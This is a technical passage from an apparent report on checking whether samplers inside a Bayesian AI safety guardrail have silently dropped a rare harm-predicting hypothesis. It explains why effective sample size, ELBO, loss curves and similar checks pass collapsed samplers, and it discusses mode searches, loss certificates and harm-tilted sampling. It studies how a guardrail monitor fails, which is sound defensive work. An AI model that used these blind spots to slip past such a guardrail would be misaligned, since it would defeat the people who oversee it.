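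Researchers could test coverage of a rare mode directly with little compute. Cutting the reward in one corner block of Kim and colleagues' 128 × 128 grid from 2 to about 0.065 would leave that block with 1% of the probability. Researchers could then report how often each trained sampler draws from that block.

The weighted buffer looks like the most direct remedy when the sampler still draws C once in a million samples, because one draw can be enough to restore C to roughly the right rate in training. If the sampler never draws C, these methods can only improve the search for it.

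| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Evidence on rare modes | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-avoiding loss (Hu and colleagues) | Strength of each correction | A different loss formula | Theory only: restores the full forward KL pull on average | Has no effect until training visits the mode; very large updates |
| Noise and replay | Source of training paths | Random actions or a store of past samples | Small to moderate gains on equal or high-reward modes | Stays near known modes |
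| Adaptive Teacher (Kim and colleagues) | Source of training paths | A second network and careful settings | Recovers many rare combinations of common parts | Misses regions that no training path enters; can be unstable |
| Loss-guided auxiliary network (Malek and colleagues) | Source of training paths | A second network | Recovers rare strings that share one rule; weak results on causal graphs | Misses unentered regions; high losses on worthless theories can attract it |
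| Epinet (Muhammad and Lahlou) | Variety of the sampler's own paths | A small extra network | None; the modes tested are four large corners | Almost no gain on large grids |
| Boosting (Dall'Antonia and colleagues) | Target of each new sampler | An accurate first sampler and backward paths from all earlier ones | None; the eight separate modes tested hold an eighth each | Errors on common modes can swamp a rare one; one version did worse than a single sampler |
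| Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo (Choi and colleagues) | Source and weighting of training paths | Many reward evaluations and a large buffer | Recovers separate modes with 2.5%, and rare combinations of common parts | Can diverge; may discard a mode whose unfinished versions score badly |

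## Checking coverage when the true posterior is unknown

After training, a team can draw from the sampler and score any hypothesis that someone writes down, but it has no draws from the exact posterior to compare with. The checks that need the least compute use only the sampler's own draws. They measure how well the sampler fits the hypotheses it produces, so a sampler that has dropped theory C can still pass them perfectly. Other checks search for hypotheses independently of the sampler, but they can find a dropped mode only if the search reaches it.

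### Counting the sampler's draws

The simplest check is to draw many hypotheses from the sampler and see which ones appear. If the sampler gives a hypothesis probability $q$, the chance that it never appears in $N$ independent draws is $(1-q)^N$, or about $e^{-qN}$, which falls to 5% when $qN$ is about 3. So if a hypothesis never appears in $N$ draws, we can be 95% confident that the sampler's probability for it is below about $3/N$, which is 0.003 after a thousand draws and 0.000003 after a million.

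This limit applies to the sampler's probability of drawing C, not to C's posterior probability. We can't tell from a thousand draws without C whether the sampler works. It has failed if C's posterior probability is 0.01, but it may be working perfectly if that probability is one in a trillion.

A collapsed sampler also runs out of new hypotheses, usually sooner than a good one, so drawing until nothing new appears does not establish coverage. A statistical rule due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing has the same limitation, because it estimates only the sampler's own total probability for everything it has not yet produced. That probability is roughly the share of draws whose hypothesis has appeared exactly once.

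Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to find a hypothesis the sampler has dropped. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) points out that the expected number of samples needed to reach a mode with sampler probability ε grows as 1/ε, and so exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the path to it.

### Effective sample size and the evidence lower bound

A stricter check compares each draw's score with the sampler's probability for it. The importance weight of a hypothesis is $w(h) = R(h)/q(h)$, where $R(h)$ is the prior times the likelihood. If the sampler is exact, every weight equals the normalising constant $Z$. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how even the weights are over the sampler's draws:

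$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(\mathbb{E}_q[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}$$

It is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when a few draws dominate. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the average of $\log w$ over the same draws. It equals $\log Z$ minus the reverse KL, so it never exceeds $\log Z$, and a higher value is better. (A GFlowNet can build one hypothesis by many paths, so in practice one often computes weights for whole paths, which makes the bound looser.)

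Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, a large benchmark of sampling methods, warn that both measures are insensitive to mode collapse because they average over the sampler's own draws. The running example shows how badly this can go:

| Sampler's probabilities for A, B and C | Exact ESS | Likely ESS from 1,000 draws | Harm estimate by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.32, 0.01 | 0.98 | about 0.98 | 0.0091 |
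| 0.605, 0.394, 0.001 | 0.925 | 0.86 to 1.00 | just under 0.001 |
| 0.606, 0.394, 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| 0.606, 0.394, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

The sampler that gives C one chance in a million has an exact ESS of about 0.01, which would be a clear warning. The ESS is this low almost entirely because C has a weight of 100, while A and B have weights of 0.0099. But 999 batches in 1,000 contain no C, so all their weights are 0.0099 and the ESS computed from them is perfect. The harmless first sampler scores lower than the two dangerous ones at the bottom.

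The ELBO has the same weakness. The exact value of $\log Z$ is −4.605, and draws without C give an ELBO of −4.615. A team could recognise this shortfall of 0.01 only if it already knew $Z$ to better than 1%.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a target with eight well-separated clusters in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced one cluster exactly and never sampled the other seven missed 87% of the probability but had an ESS between 0.979 and 0.996. Normalizing flows trained with reverse KL reached only two of the eight clusters and missed 78–87% of the probability, but still had an ESS between 0.907 and 0.965.

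Xu proves that if a sampler matches the posterior exactly on some set of modes and never leaves that set, its weights are all equal, so its ESS is 1 at any sample size, however much probability lies outside the set. Xu also proves a bound for samplers that are only approximately right. If the sampler's log-probabilities are within δ of those of the posterior renormalised to the modes it covers, the ESS is at least $e^{-4\delta}$. For δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.96, whether the sampler has missed 1% of the posterior or 99%.

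Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026) use the term "fake ESS" for a high effective sample size (ESS) from a sampler that has missed a mode, in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*. They add that it can occur even after training with forward KL on approximate posterior samples. If those samples and the trained sampler both omit a mode, the remaining importance weights can be nearly uniform, which makes the ESS high.

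Checks based on the gradient of the log-posterior, which does not depend on $Z$, are no better. One such check, the kernel Stein discrepancy, compares the sampler's draws with this gradient. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) shows that, for two distant modes, the discrepancy fails to detect wrong proportions unless the sample is very large. This is because the relative size of the modes barely affects the gradient near each one.

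Averaging $\log w$ over draws from the posterior instead of the sampler gives an evidence upper bound (EUBO), which equals $\log Z$ plus the forward KL. Blessing and colleagues recommend it for measuring mode collapse. In the running example it is −4.523, and the gap between it and the ELBO would be a useful warning. But computing it requires exact posterior draws, so it is mainly suited to benchmarks. For Sudoku puzzles, *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) uses a substitute built from completions within 20 digit changes of a known solution. The substitute is no longer a true upper bound, and it doesn't cover completions further from that solution. A guardrail's version would likewise test only theories close to ones its builders already had.

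### Comparing normalising constants

The average weight of the sampler's draws estimates $Z$. In a batch without C, this average is 0.0099, while the correct value of $Z$ is 0.01. If another method could estimate $Z$ accurately, the 1% gap would show that a theory is missing.

Xu makes this exact by splitting the missing mass into two parts. Lost mass is the posterior probability of modes that the sampler never reaches. Misallocated mass is the total shortfall on modes that it does reach. The average weight is an unbiased estimate not of $Z$ but of

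$$Z \times (1 - \text{lost mass})$$

The gap between the two constants therefore measures the lost mass and is unaffected by how the sampler divides probability among the modes it covers. If a sampler gives every mode some probability, its expected average weight is exactly $Z$, even if the proportions are wrong. Comparing the constants would then show no gap, however much computation was used. ESS has the opposite weakness. It falls when wrong proportions make the weights uneven, but it can't detect lost modes because losing a mode doesn't have that effect on the weights.

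The sampler that gives C a probability of one in a million has, strictly speaking, misallocated mass rather than lost it, but whether the average weight reveals the difference depends on the number of draws. With a thousand draws, the sampler almost never produces C, so its average weight falls 1% short, just as it would if C had probability zero.

The comparison still needs a reference estimate of $Z$ that includes C. Xu used a carefully tuned sequential Monte Carlo method for this and tested it on samplers with known faults. One target was the eight-cluster mixture, and the other was a 16-dimensional version of ManyWell with 32 modes. The last column of the table is a check that Xu proposes:

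| Target and fault | Lost mass | Misallocated mass | ESS | Missing mass by comparing constants | Missing mass by Xu's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManyWell, no fault | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ManyWell, all modes made equally likely | 0 | 0.637 | 0.144 | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| ManyWell, rarest quarter of modes dropped | 0.008 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Eight clusters, rarest quarter dropped | 0.104 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.058 | 0.104 |

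The third row is the closest published test to the loss of theory C. The sampler had dropped eight rare modes with a combined probability of 0.8%, yet ESS was perfect and the reference method detected no missing modes. Xu explains that the reference typically errs in this direction when its budget is small, because it has to cover the whole target while the collapsed sampler concentrates on part of it. If the reference also misses C, both constants are 0.0099 and there is no gap between them.

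### Comparing independent runs

A team might train several samplers from different random starting points and compare the probabilities they give each hypothesis. If two runs give the same hypothesis very different probabilities, at least one is wrong. Disagreement is therefore strong evidence of a fault, while agreement is much weaker evidence of coverage.

*Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) reports a failure on a 31 × 31 grid with rewards in concentric rings. Three independent GFlowNets were trained with trajectory balance for each of three sets of random seeds. Each of the nine networks assigned less than one part in four billion of its probability to an outer region that held 80% of the target probability, so reweighting the three networks in a set could not have corrected the result.

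Samplers with the same architecture and objective tend to find the same easy modes. Younis and colleagues observed this with up to 64 independent GFlowNets, and proposed training a classifier that assigns each network its own region of the space. On a genome design task with 1,024 optimal solutions, 64 independent networks together found 31% of the optima, and 64 specialised networks found 39%. Specialised runs are therefore a better cross-check than repeated ones, but even combined they missed most of the optima.

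### Searching for modes without the sampler

Xu argues that detecting a missing mode should take less work than repairing the sampler, since detection requires only one point inside the mode and an estimate of its size. The proposed check applies to hypotheses described by continuous parameters. It runs an optimiser from many widely scattered points to find nearby peaks of the posterior, using curvature as well as slope in the final stage, and then merges duplicate peaks.

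Next, it estimates the probability mass around each peak from the peak's height and width. If $x_j$ is the peak, $d$ the number of dimensions and $A_j$ the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log R$ there, the estimate is

$$m_j = R(x_j)\,\frac{(2\pi)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det A_j}}$$

This is the exact mass if the peak is a Gaussian. Dividing each $m_j$ by their sum gives estimated posterior probabilities $\hat p_j$. Finally, the check assigns each of the sampler's draws to the nearest peak, which gives the sampler's share $\hat q_j$, and adds up the shortfalls:

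$$\hat M = \sum_j \max(\hat p_j - \hat q_j,\, 0)$$

The Gaussian approximation is crude, but an error common to all the peaks cancels when the masses are divided by their sum. Xu proves that if the search has found every peak and each peak's error is within a factor of 1 ± η of a common value, the estimate is off by at most 2η/(1 − η). The posterior probability of C is 0.01, so guaranteeing an error smaller than that requires η below about 0.005.

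With 256 starting points, the check used about 2.7% of the compute needed to train the sampler. Its average error was 0.0014 on ManyWell and 0.0008 on a rotated and stretched version. The best sequential Monte Carlo reference had errors of 0.008 and 0.11 on these targets and used 2.8 times as much compute as training. On the eight clusters, the check's error was 0.018, slightly worse than the reference's 0.015, but using 1,024 starting points reduced it to 0.0001 and took 10.4% of the training compute.

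The check takes longer as the number of dimensions grows because of the second derivatives. At 128 dimensions it took 18.7% of the training time, and Xu estimates that at around 700 dimensions it would take as long as training.

The check doesn't need the sampler's probability for a draw, so it also works for samplers where ESS and the ELBO are undefined. Xu trained one such sampler twice on ManyWell, changing a single setting. One version reached one of the 32 modes and missed 57% of the probability, while the other reached all 32 but misallocated 56%. The check estimated both figures to within 0.6 percentage points.

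### When the search is incomplete

The estimate can be wrong if the list of peaks is incomplete. Suppose the posterior has two modes, each with half the probability, and both the sampler and the search find only the first. Every draw then matches the only known peak, and the estimated missing mass is zero instead of 0.5. An incomplete list can also make the estimate too high, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the missing mass.

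Xu therefore adds a test of the search. The estimate is accepted only if going from a quarter of the starts to all of them increases the total mass and the number of peaks by less than 10% each, and if peaks reached from only one start hold less than 5% of the mass. Xu tried this on 60 runs, covering three targets, four search budgets and five random seeds. Sixteen runs passed, and in 15 of them the estimate was within 0.01 of the true value. The test also rejected many accurate runs, which is safe but wastes effort.

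An accuracy of 0.01 is not enough for theory C. Most of the 15 accurate runs had errors below 0.001, but the criteria do not identify which ones. The formula for $\hat M$ also counts shortfalls and ignores excesses, so random errors push it above zero even for a perfect sampler. With nothing missing, $\hat M$ was 0.098 on the eight clusters with 256 starts and 0.006 with 1,024. The estimate of 0.012 for the eight dropped ManyWell modes is hard to interpret because the same check gave 0.007 for a perfect sampler. Xu advises against trusting any estimate below about 0.1 unless the search has passed its test.

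Passing the test is weak evidence about modes that are hard to reach. If one start has a probability α of climbing to a given mode, all $R$ starts miss it with probability $(1 - \alpha)^R$. With 1,024 starts and α of one in 10,000, the probability of missing it is 90%. Both the full search and the quarter search then omit the mode, and every growth measure looks perfect. In one run on the eight clusters, the search found the same four at both budgets. The total mass did not grow, but the estimate was wrong by 0.29.

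A mode can hold much of the probability and still be hard to find. Xu tried a short search on a standard physics problem, a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements, expecting it to find the arrangements that held most of the probability. It did at low temperature, but there a single arrangement held all the probability, so there were no other modes to miss. At higher temperatures, the arrangements found from 500 starts held only about 3–4% of the probability held by those found from 6,000 starts. The modes with the most probability were broad and shallow, and the optimiser rarely reached them. The check has therefore not been shown to work on a realistic landscape with many modes.

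The theories in a guardrail may be causal graphs or computer programs, which are discrete, so they have no second derivatives and Xu's mass formula does not apply. A single discrete theory does not need the formula, because its score is its mass up to the factor $Z$. Clusters are harder, because one would have to add up the scores of all their members, such as the 1,000 variants of C in the earlier example. A builder could adapt the search by starting from many random theories and repeatedly making the small change that most improves the score. Nobody has shown how often such a search would find a theory like C.

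### Why no finite search can rule out a missing mode

Xu proves that no algorithm can certify from a finite number of evaluations that no mass is missing, even if it uses earlier results to choose where to search next.

For the proof, suppose we run the algorithm on a posterior with no missing mass and record every point it evaluates. We then add a narrow bump, far from all those points, that holds, say, 99% of the total probability. At the recorded points, the bump is too small to register at the computer's precision. The algorithm therefore takes the same steps and gives the same answer for both posteriors, although the missing mass is zero in one and at least 99% in the other.

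The argument is simpler for discrete theories, because a theory that nobody has scored could have a high score. If the data are also discrete, the likelihood is at most 1, so a theory's score cannot exceed its prior probability. In the running example, where $Z$ is 0.01, a team could guarantee that unscored theories hold less than 1% of the posterior by scoring theories until less than 0.0001 of the prior is left unscored.

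That limit is useless for realistic data. Suppose the best known theories give each of 1,000 observations a probability of one half. $Z$ is then at most about 10<sup>−301</sup>, unless some unknown theory does better, and the unscored prior would have to be below 10<sup>−303</sup> for the limit to be useful. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, this means scoring roughly every theory of up to 1,000 bits. A finite search can find a missing hypothesis, but failing to find one never proves that none is missing.

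### Comparing probabilities in small groups

Flow Consistency in Subgraphs (FCS), from da Silva, Alves and colleagues' *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (2025), is designed to check GFlowNets over discrete objects without using $Z$ or second derivatives. For a small group of objects, it rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each set sums to 1 within the group, then measures the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. FCS is the average of this distance over many groups.

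In the running example with groups of two, A and B have exactly the right ratio, so their distance is zero. The distance is 0.016 for A and C and 0.025 for B and C. The average over the three pairs is about 0.014, more than the total variation of 0.01 over all three theories.

da Silva and colleagues found that FCS followed total variation closely, with rank correlations of 0.99 when generating sets and 0.90 for sequences, and was up to a thousand times faster to compute. *Signal from Structure*, a 2026 paper on training GFlowNets, uses it for the same purpose: *Signal from Structure* (2026) compares methods on graph problems too large for an exact distance.

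They also showed that the more popular scores can mislead. Two modified GFlowNets that provably sample from the wrong distribution found more high-reward objects than an ordinary GFlowNet. Both also scored 100% on a common "accuracy" measure, which compares the average reward of the samples with the correct average. The ordinary GFlowNet, which had learned the target well, scored 94% on sets and 81% on bags (sets that allow repeats). A count of high-reward discoveries is therefore poor evidence that a sampler draws objects in the right proportions, and no evidence about how often it draws a low-scoring theory like C.

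If every possible group has some chance of being selected, FCS is zero only for a perfect sampler. In practice, the groups are batches of objects generated by some policy. If that policy is the faulty sampler, C almost never appears in a group, and FCS is zero on every group without C. The bound that links FCS to total variation also contains a term proportional to the number of possible objects divided by twice the group size. For causal graphs on ten variables and groups of 1,000, that ratio is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so the bound is vacuous unless the remaining error is tiny.

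### What a low training loss can guarantee

Every GFlowNet training run also produces a loss that can be monitored without extra computation, but its average over the sampler's own paths barely reflects a lost mode. A smooth loss curve can be a symptom of collapse. In *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) trained samplers on four-dimensional grids with a block of high reward in each of 16 corners. With 16 cells per side, the loss spiked as the sampler discovered new corners. With 32 cells per side, the sampler trained with trajectory balance had a smoother loss curve because it usually stayed in one corner. Its total error was 1.875, exactly the error expected from a sampler that covers only one of the 16 corners.

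The loss on individual paths is more informative than the average loss. Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of depth $h$ in which each internal node has $g$ children, so there are $g^h$ leaves. The sampler has correctly learned a reward of 1 for every leaf except one, whose reward is a tiny number $\varepsilon$. If that leaf's reward then rises to 1, adding "one more mode", the total variation distance between the sampler and the new target is only about $1/g^h$, but the loss on the path to the new mode is $(\log \varepsilon)^2$.

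With three branches, ten levels and ε of one in a million, there are 59,049 leaves, the total variation is about 0.000017, and the loss on the new path is 191. Lei and colleagues treat this mismatch as a source of instability, since one path can dominate an update even when the sampler is almost correct overall. The mismatch is an advantage for a guardrail, because if the new leaf is the theory that predicts disaster, a large loss is the appropriate signal for an error that total variation makes look negligible.

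Their remedy for the instability adds the same "reference flow" to the numerator and denominator of the loss, which removes much of that signal. On the path to C, the model's flow is 0.00000001 and the required flow is 0.0001. Adding 0.001 to both reduces the loss from 85 to 0.009. The amount added varies by path, and the method's guarantees account for it, but a builder should monitor the original loss alongside the adjusted one.

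Lei and colleagues also prove that a low loss on every path does guarantee a good sampler. If trajectory balance is at most $c^2$ everywhere, then the flow along each path is within a factor of $e^c$ of the required flow. Adding up all the paths shows that the learned $Z$ is also within a factor of $e^c$ of the correct one. Combining the two gives

$$q(h) \ge e^{-2c}\,p(h) \;\text{ for every } h, \qquad\quad \text{total variation} \le 1 - e^{-2c}$$

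The inequality on the left is an intermediate step in the proof, but it is more useful here than the result on the right because it guarantees each hypothesis a fraction of its own posterior probability, however rare the hypothesis is. A loss of at most 0.01 on every path would leave C with at least 82% of its posterior probability. Even a maximum loss of 1 would leave C with a probability of at least 0.00135, which is enough for the averaging guardrail to block the action.

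The catch is the word "every", since nobody can check all the paths. So Lei and colleagues replace the full check with a sample. They draw $m$ paths from the target, by drawing a hypothesis from the exact posterior and working backwards with the backward policy, and $n$ paths from the sampler. If all of them have a loss of at most $c^2$, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

$$\text{total variation} \le e^{2c} - 1 + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{m} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

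The bound does not depend on the number of possible hypotheses. Suppose a builder wants each of the three error terms to be below 0.001, the guardrail's threshold. At 95% confidence, α is 0.025, and the sampling terms require about 3,700 paths of each kind. The first term requires $c$ to be below about 0.0005, so the loss must be below 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> on every sampled path. In the running example, the faulty sampler overestimates A's probability by only 1%, but the loss on the path to A is about 400 times that limit. The loss on the path to C is more than 300 million times the limit.

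The number of paths is manageable, but the first group has to come from the exact posterior. Those 3,700 draws would include theory C about 37 times, so anyone who could make them could see that the learned sampler was missing C without using a theorem. They would also have little need for a learned sampler.

When exact draws are unavailable, Lei and colleagues use a buffer of the highest-reward objects found during training. The certificate applies only to the sampler's relative probabilities within the buffer. If the buffer contains only A and B, the sampler that has lost C passes perfectly, because its learned $Z$ also omits C's reward. Lei and colleagues extend the guarantee to the whole space if the buffer holds nearly all the reward. Checking that condition requires knowing how much reward lies outside the buffer, and even a buffer with 99% of the reward can exclude C.

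Their experiments used exact draws from the target distribution for the trees and grids, and a buffer of 10,000 sequences for an RNA design task. The estimated bounds tracked the measured error well on the trees and were more conservative on the harder grids. Their training method had the lowest total error on the 32-cell grid, 0.663 against 0.674 for the best alternative. On the RNA task, its final sampler produced 704 of the 8,967 high-reward sequences in 100,000 draws, compared with 620 for the next best method in the main comparison. Training reached the target certified total variation of 0.01 only on the simplest tree, which has 243 leaves.

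### Errors smaller than the score can detect

A sampler with a certified total variation of 0.01 could still drop C, because dropping it changes both the total variation and the missing mass by exactly 0.01. A total error of 0.663 on the 32-cell grid corresponds to a total variation of about 0.33, more than 30 times what losing C would add.

Measuring total variation finely enough also takes a very large number of samples. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) gives an algorithm that estimates it to within ζ for objects made of $n$ yes-or-no choices, and the number of samples it needs grows as $n^2/\zeta^4$. These are conditional samples, in which the tester fixes some choices and the sampler fills in the rest. For the 90 possible arrows between ten variables and ζ = 0.005, the formula gives about 13 trillion samples before constant factors. The algorithm also assumes that the target distribution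 is known, but a guardrail's posterior is known only up to $Z$.

Total variation equals the plain missing mass, so a value well below the threshold would be enough for the averaging rule, but not for a cautious-theory rule with a small α.

At the accuracy that current checks achieve, the score, like reverse KL, cannot distinguish the loss of C from a harmless shift, since moving 0.01 of probability from A to B also gives a total variation of 0.01. Weighting each shortfall by the harm its hypothesis predicts separates the two errors, giving a harm-weighted missing mass of 0.009 for the loss of C and 0.000001 for the shift.

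## Testing the sampler on specific harmful hypotheses

A team can compute the score of any hypothesis that someone has written down and estimate how often the sampler would draw it. The team can therefore test the sampler on specific hypotheses that predict harm without knowing the rest of the posterior. To do this, the team would collect such hypotheses, measure how much probability the sampler gives each one, and repeat the exercise on small problems whose exact posterior is known. The test would easily detect the loss of theory C, but only if C is among the hypotheses collected.

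### Hypotheses from experts and language models

Experts in the field are the obvious source of harmful hypotheses to test. A chemist asked how a high-temperature process could go wrong might well suggest a runaway reaction. The team then has to express that hypothesis in the sampler's language for theories, because otherwise it has no prior or likelihood. If the language can't express it, the hypothesis is outside the hypothesis space, and no change to the sampler will help.

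Language models can write far more candidate hypotheses than a panel of experts, but there is little evidence on how well they generate rare ones. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models update probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. In their ProteinWorld tasks, the model receives eight invented protein classes, the prior probability of each, the rules that link classes to measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. It must then output the posterior.

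None of the models did this accurately without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior when it had a simple formula. When the calculation required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, failed with reasoning alone but nearly matched the reference once it could run code. In one example with four classes, the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, and it gave zero probability to two classes whose correct posterior probabilities were about 0.16 and 0.26. With code, it gave them 0.15 and 0.27.

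In ProteinWorld, the model only weighs hypotheses that the researchers supply. In the other task, a game of 20 Questions, the model proposes its own candidate animals and adds new ones after each answer. But the reference posterior covers only the animals on the model's current list, so comparing the model's weights with it does not count a missing correct animal as an error. Omitting the correct animal does reduce the model's chance of identifying it, but so do poor questions and poor weights. The study therefore does not measure how often a language model would propose a hypothesis like C.

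The game also removes any candidate to which the model assigns less than a 20% chance of fitting all the answers. A guardrail team should not copy this filter, because the data are only about one twenty-fourth as probable under C as under A, so the filter could easily remove C.

The test also needs the probability of harm under each hypothesis, and a language model can give contradictory probabilities when asked for them in separate chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and, in another chat, a 90% chance that it would close below $140, even though any close below $140 is also below $150. When each question had its own chat, Filbry and colleagues found contradictions in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When related questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10%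 for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. A team would therefore do better to ask about A, B and C together.

### The harm-tilted posterior

A team can also train a second sampler to look for harmful hypotheses. Its target is the harm-tilted posterior for an action $a$, which multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the harm probability it gives the action and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

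$$p_{\text{tilt}}(h \mid a) = \frac{P(h \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h, D)}{\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h', D)}$$

The products for A, B and C are 0.00006, 0.000039 and 0.009, which add up to about 0.0091. C's share is 0.009/0.0091, so tilting raises C's probability from 1% to about 99%. A thousand exact draws would include C about 989 times instead of about 10.

Training this sampler does not require the posterior itself. A GFlowNet can use the ordinary reward times the harm probability, $R(h)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h, D)$, and it learns its own normalising constant, $Z_{\text{tilt}}$. In the example this is about 0.000091. Dividing it by the original constant of 0.01 gives 0.0091, which is the posterior predictive harm. This holds in general:

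$$\frac{Z_{\text{tilt}}}{Z} = \sum_h \frac{R(h)}{Z}\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h, D) = P(\text{harm} \mid a, D)$$

*Expectation Programming* (2021) describes the same idea under the name "target-aware inference". If the function to be averaged is known in advance, one can write its average in terms of normalising constants and estimate each constant separately. This is often more accurate than averaging over posterior draws. The general version needs three constants because the function may be negative, but two are enough for a harm probability because it cannot be negative.

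In the running example, this corrects the guardrail's estimate even if the original sampler still misses C. Dividing 0.000091 by the faulty sampler's learned $Z$ of 0.0099 gives a harm estimate of 0.0092, close to the correct 0.0091. The correction works only if the tilted sampler has found C.

### Borrowing from rare-event simulation

Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that a bridge or a power grid fails, because ordinary simulations almost never include a failure. Importance sampling simulates failures more often and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. The ideal distribution to draw from is proportional to each outcome's probability times the quantity being averaged, which here is the harm-tilted posterior. Every draw from it contributes the same value, $Z_{\text{tilt}}$, so the estimate has no sampling noise. A team sampling from the exact posterior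 instead would need about 9,700 draws to estimate the harm of 0.0091 with a standard error of 10%.

Tilting can also proceed in stages, by raising the harm probability to a power that grows from 0 to 1. C's share is 1% at a power of 0, 9% at 0.25, 49% at 0.5 and 99% at 1. *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration* (2025) uses a method based on such gradual changes to estimate averages of a known function. A version for this sequence computes the average log harm probability at each stage. This average rises from −9.1 at the start to −0.2 at the end, and its mean over all powers is −4.7, the natural log of 0.0091.

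Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of rising thresholds. It starts with a population of random hypotheses, keeps those whose harm probability exceeds a low threshold, copies and slightly changes the survivors, then raises the threshold and repeats. If a tenth survive each round, six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. With a population of 1,000, this takes several thousand hypotheses plus the computation needed to change them, while ordinary sampling would need about 100 million draws for a standard error of 10%.

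Splitting works only if some hypotheses lie between safe and catastrophic. In the running example, the harm probability jumps from 0.0001 to 0.9, so no intermediate threshold can help the search towards C. Splitting would work better if some theories predicted a slightly unstable reaction and others a very unstable one.

### Missed modes and false alarms

A tilted sampler can drop modes just as the original did. Dropping C from the tilted posterior gives a reverse KL of about 4.5, 450 times the figure for the ordinary posterior. But if the tilted sampler starts as a copy of the faulty one and trains on its own draws, it still visits C only once in a million draws. The expected gradient on C's score is then about −0.000018, only twice as strong as before. Tilting greatly increases the penalty for dropping C but doesn't make C much easier to find, so the tilted sampler still needs an exploration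 method.

The tilted sampler may overlook less likely dangers once it has found C. A second hypothesis with a posterior of 0.0001 and a harm probability of 0.9 would have about 1% of the tilted posterior, the same share that C has of the ordinary posterior. A team can look for such a hypothesis by setting the rewards of those already found to zero and training the sampler again.

Conversely, a tilted sampler produces alarming hypotheses even for a safe action, because its probabilities always sum to 1. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm under every ordinary theory, but a far-fetched theory with a posterior probability of one in a million predicts certain disaster. The tilted sampler draws the far-fetched theory 99.9% of the time, although the posterior predictive harm is only about one in a million. Teams should therefore judge an alarm by the ratio of the two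 normalising constants, not by how often the tilted sampler repeats it.

If a neural network estimates the harm probabilities, tilting also increases the sampling of hypotheses whose harm the network overestimates. A harmless variant of A with a posterior of 0.05 and a mistaken harm probability of 0.9 would appear five times as often as C. A person or a more reliable model should check each hypothesis's harm prediction before it is added to the test list.

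### Estimating the sampler's probability for one hypothesis

Once C is on the list, the team needs to know how often the sampler would produce it. Sampling until C appears would take about a million draws. With a GFlowNet, the team can estimate this much faster by starting from the finished hypothesis and working backwards.

The sampler's probability for a hypothesis $h$ is the sum of the forward probabilities of all the paths $\tau$ that build it. Multiplying and dividing each term by the backward probability $P_B(\tau \mid h)$ turns this sum into an average over backward paths:

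$$q(h) = \sum_{\tau \to h} P_F(\tau) = \sum_{\tau \to h} P_B(\tau \mid h)\,\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau \mid h)} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_B(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau \mid h)}\right]$$

To use the formula, one takes the finished hypothesis $h$ apart at random with the backward policy, then divides the probability that the forward policy builds $h$ along that path by the probability that the backward policy takes it apart along the same path. The average of this ratio over many random paths is an unbiased estimate of $q(h)$.

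Suppose C is a causal graph with two arrows, which the sampler can add in either order. The forward policy gives one order a probability of 0.0000009 and the other 0.0000001, and the backward policy chooses each half the time. Dividing the forward probability of a single backward path by its backward probability gives an estimate of either 0.0000018 or 0.0000002. The average is 0.000001, which is the sampler's total probability of generating C.

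Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that when a sampler's average loss on its own paths is zero, all backward paths to an object it covers give the same estimate of that object's probability, so one path is enough. But estimates for a dropped hypothesis may differ enormously between paths, because training has hardly included them. Suppose a sampler gives a ten-arrow graph its correct probability of 0.01 but always adds the arrows in the same order. If the backward policy chooses evenly among the 3.6 million possible orders, 1,000 backward paths have only about a 0.03% chance of including that order. Otherwise, the estimate is zero, and the test wrongly indicates that the sampler has dropped the graph.

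Large overestimates are more dangerous than large underestimates, but less likely. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. If the estimate for C is 0.01, the team can be 95% confident that the true value is at least 0.0005. A very low estimate needs a second check, such as a search for the construction order that is most probable under the forward policy, because the forward probability of any one path to $h$ is a lower bound on $q(h)$.

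For small graphs, the team can calculate the probability of reaching a graph without sampling. This probability is a sum over the graph's arrows, where each term is the probability of reaching the graph without that arrow, times the probability of adding the arrow next. A computer can start from the empty graph and work upwards, visiting each partial graph only once. A ten-arrow graph has 1,024 partial graphs, far fewer than its 3.6 million build orders. A 20-arrow graph has about a million partial graphs, and beyond that size sampling backward paths soon becomes the only practical option.

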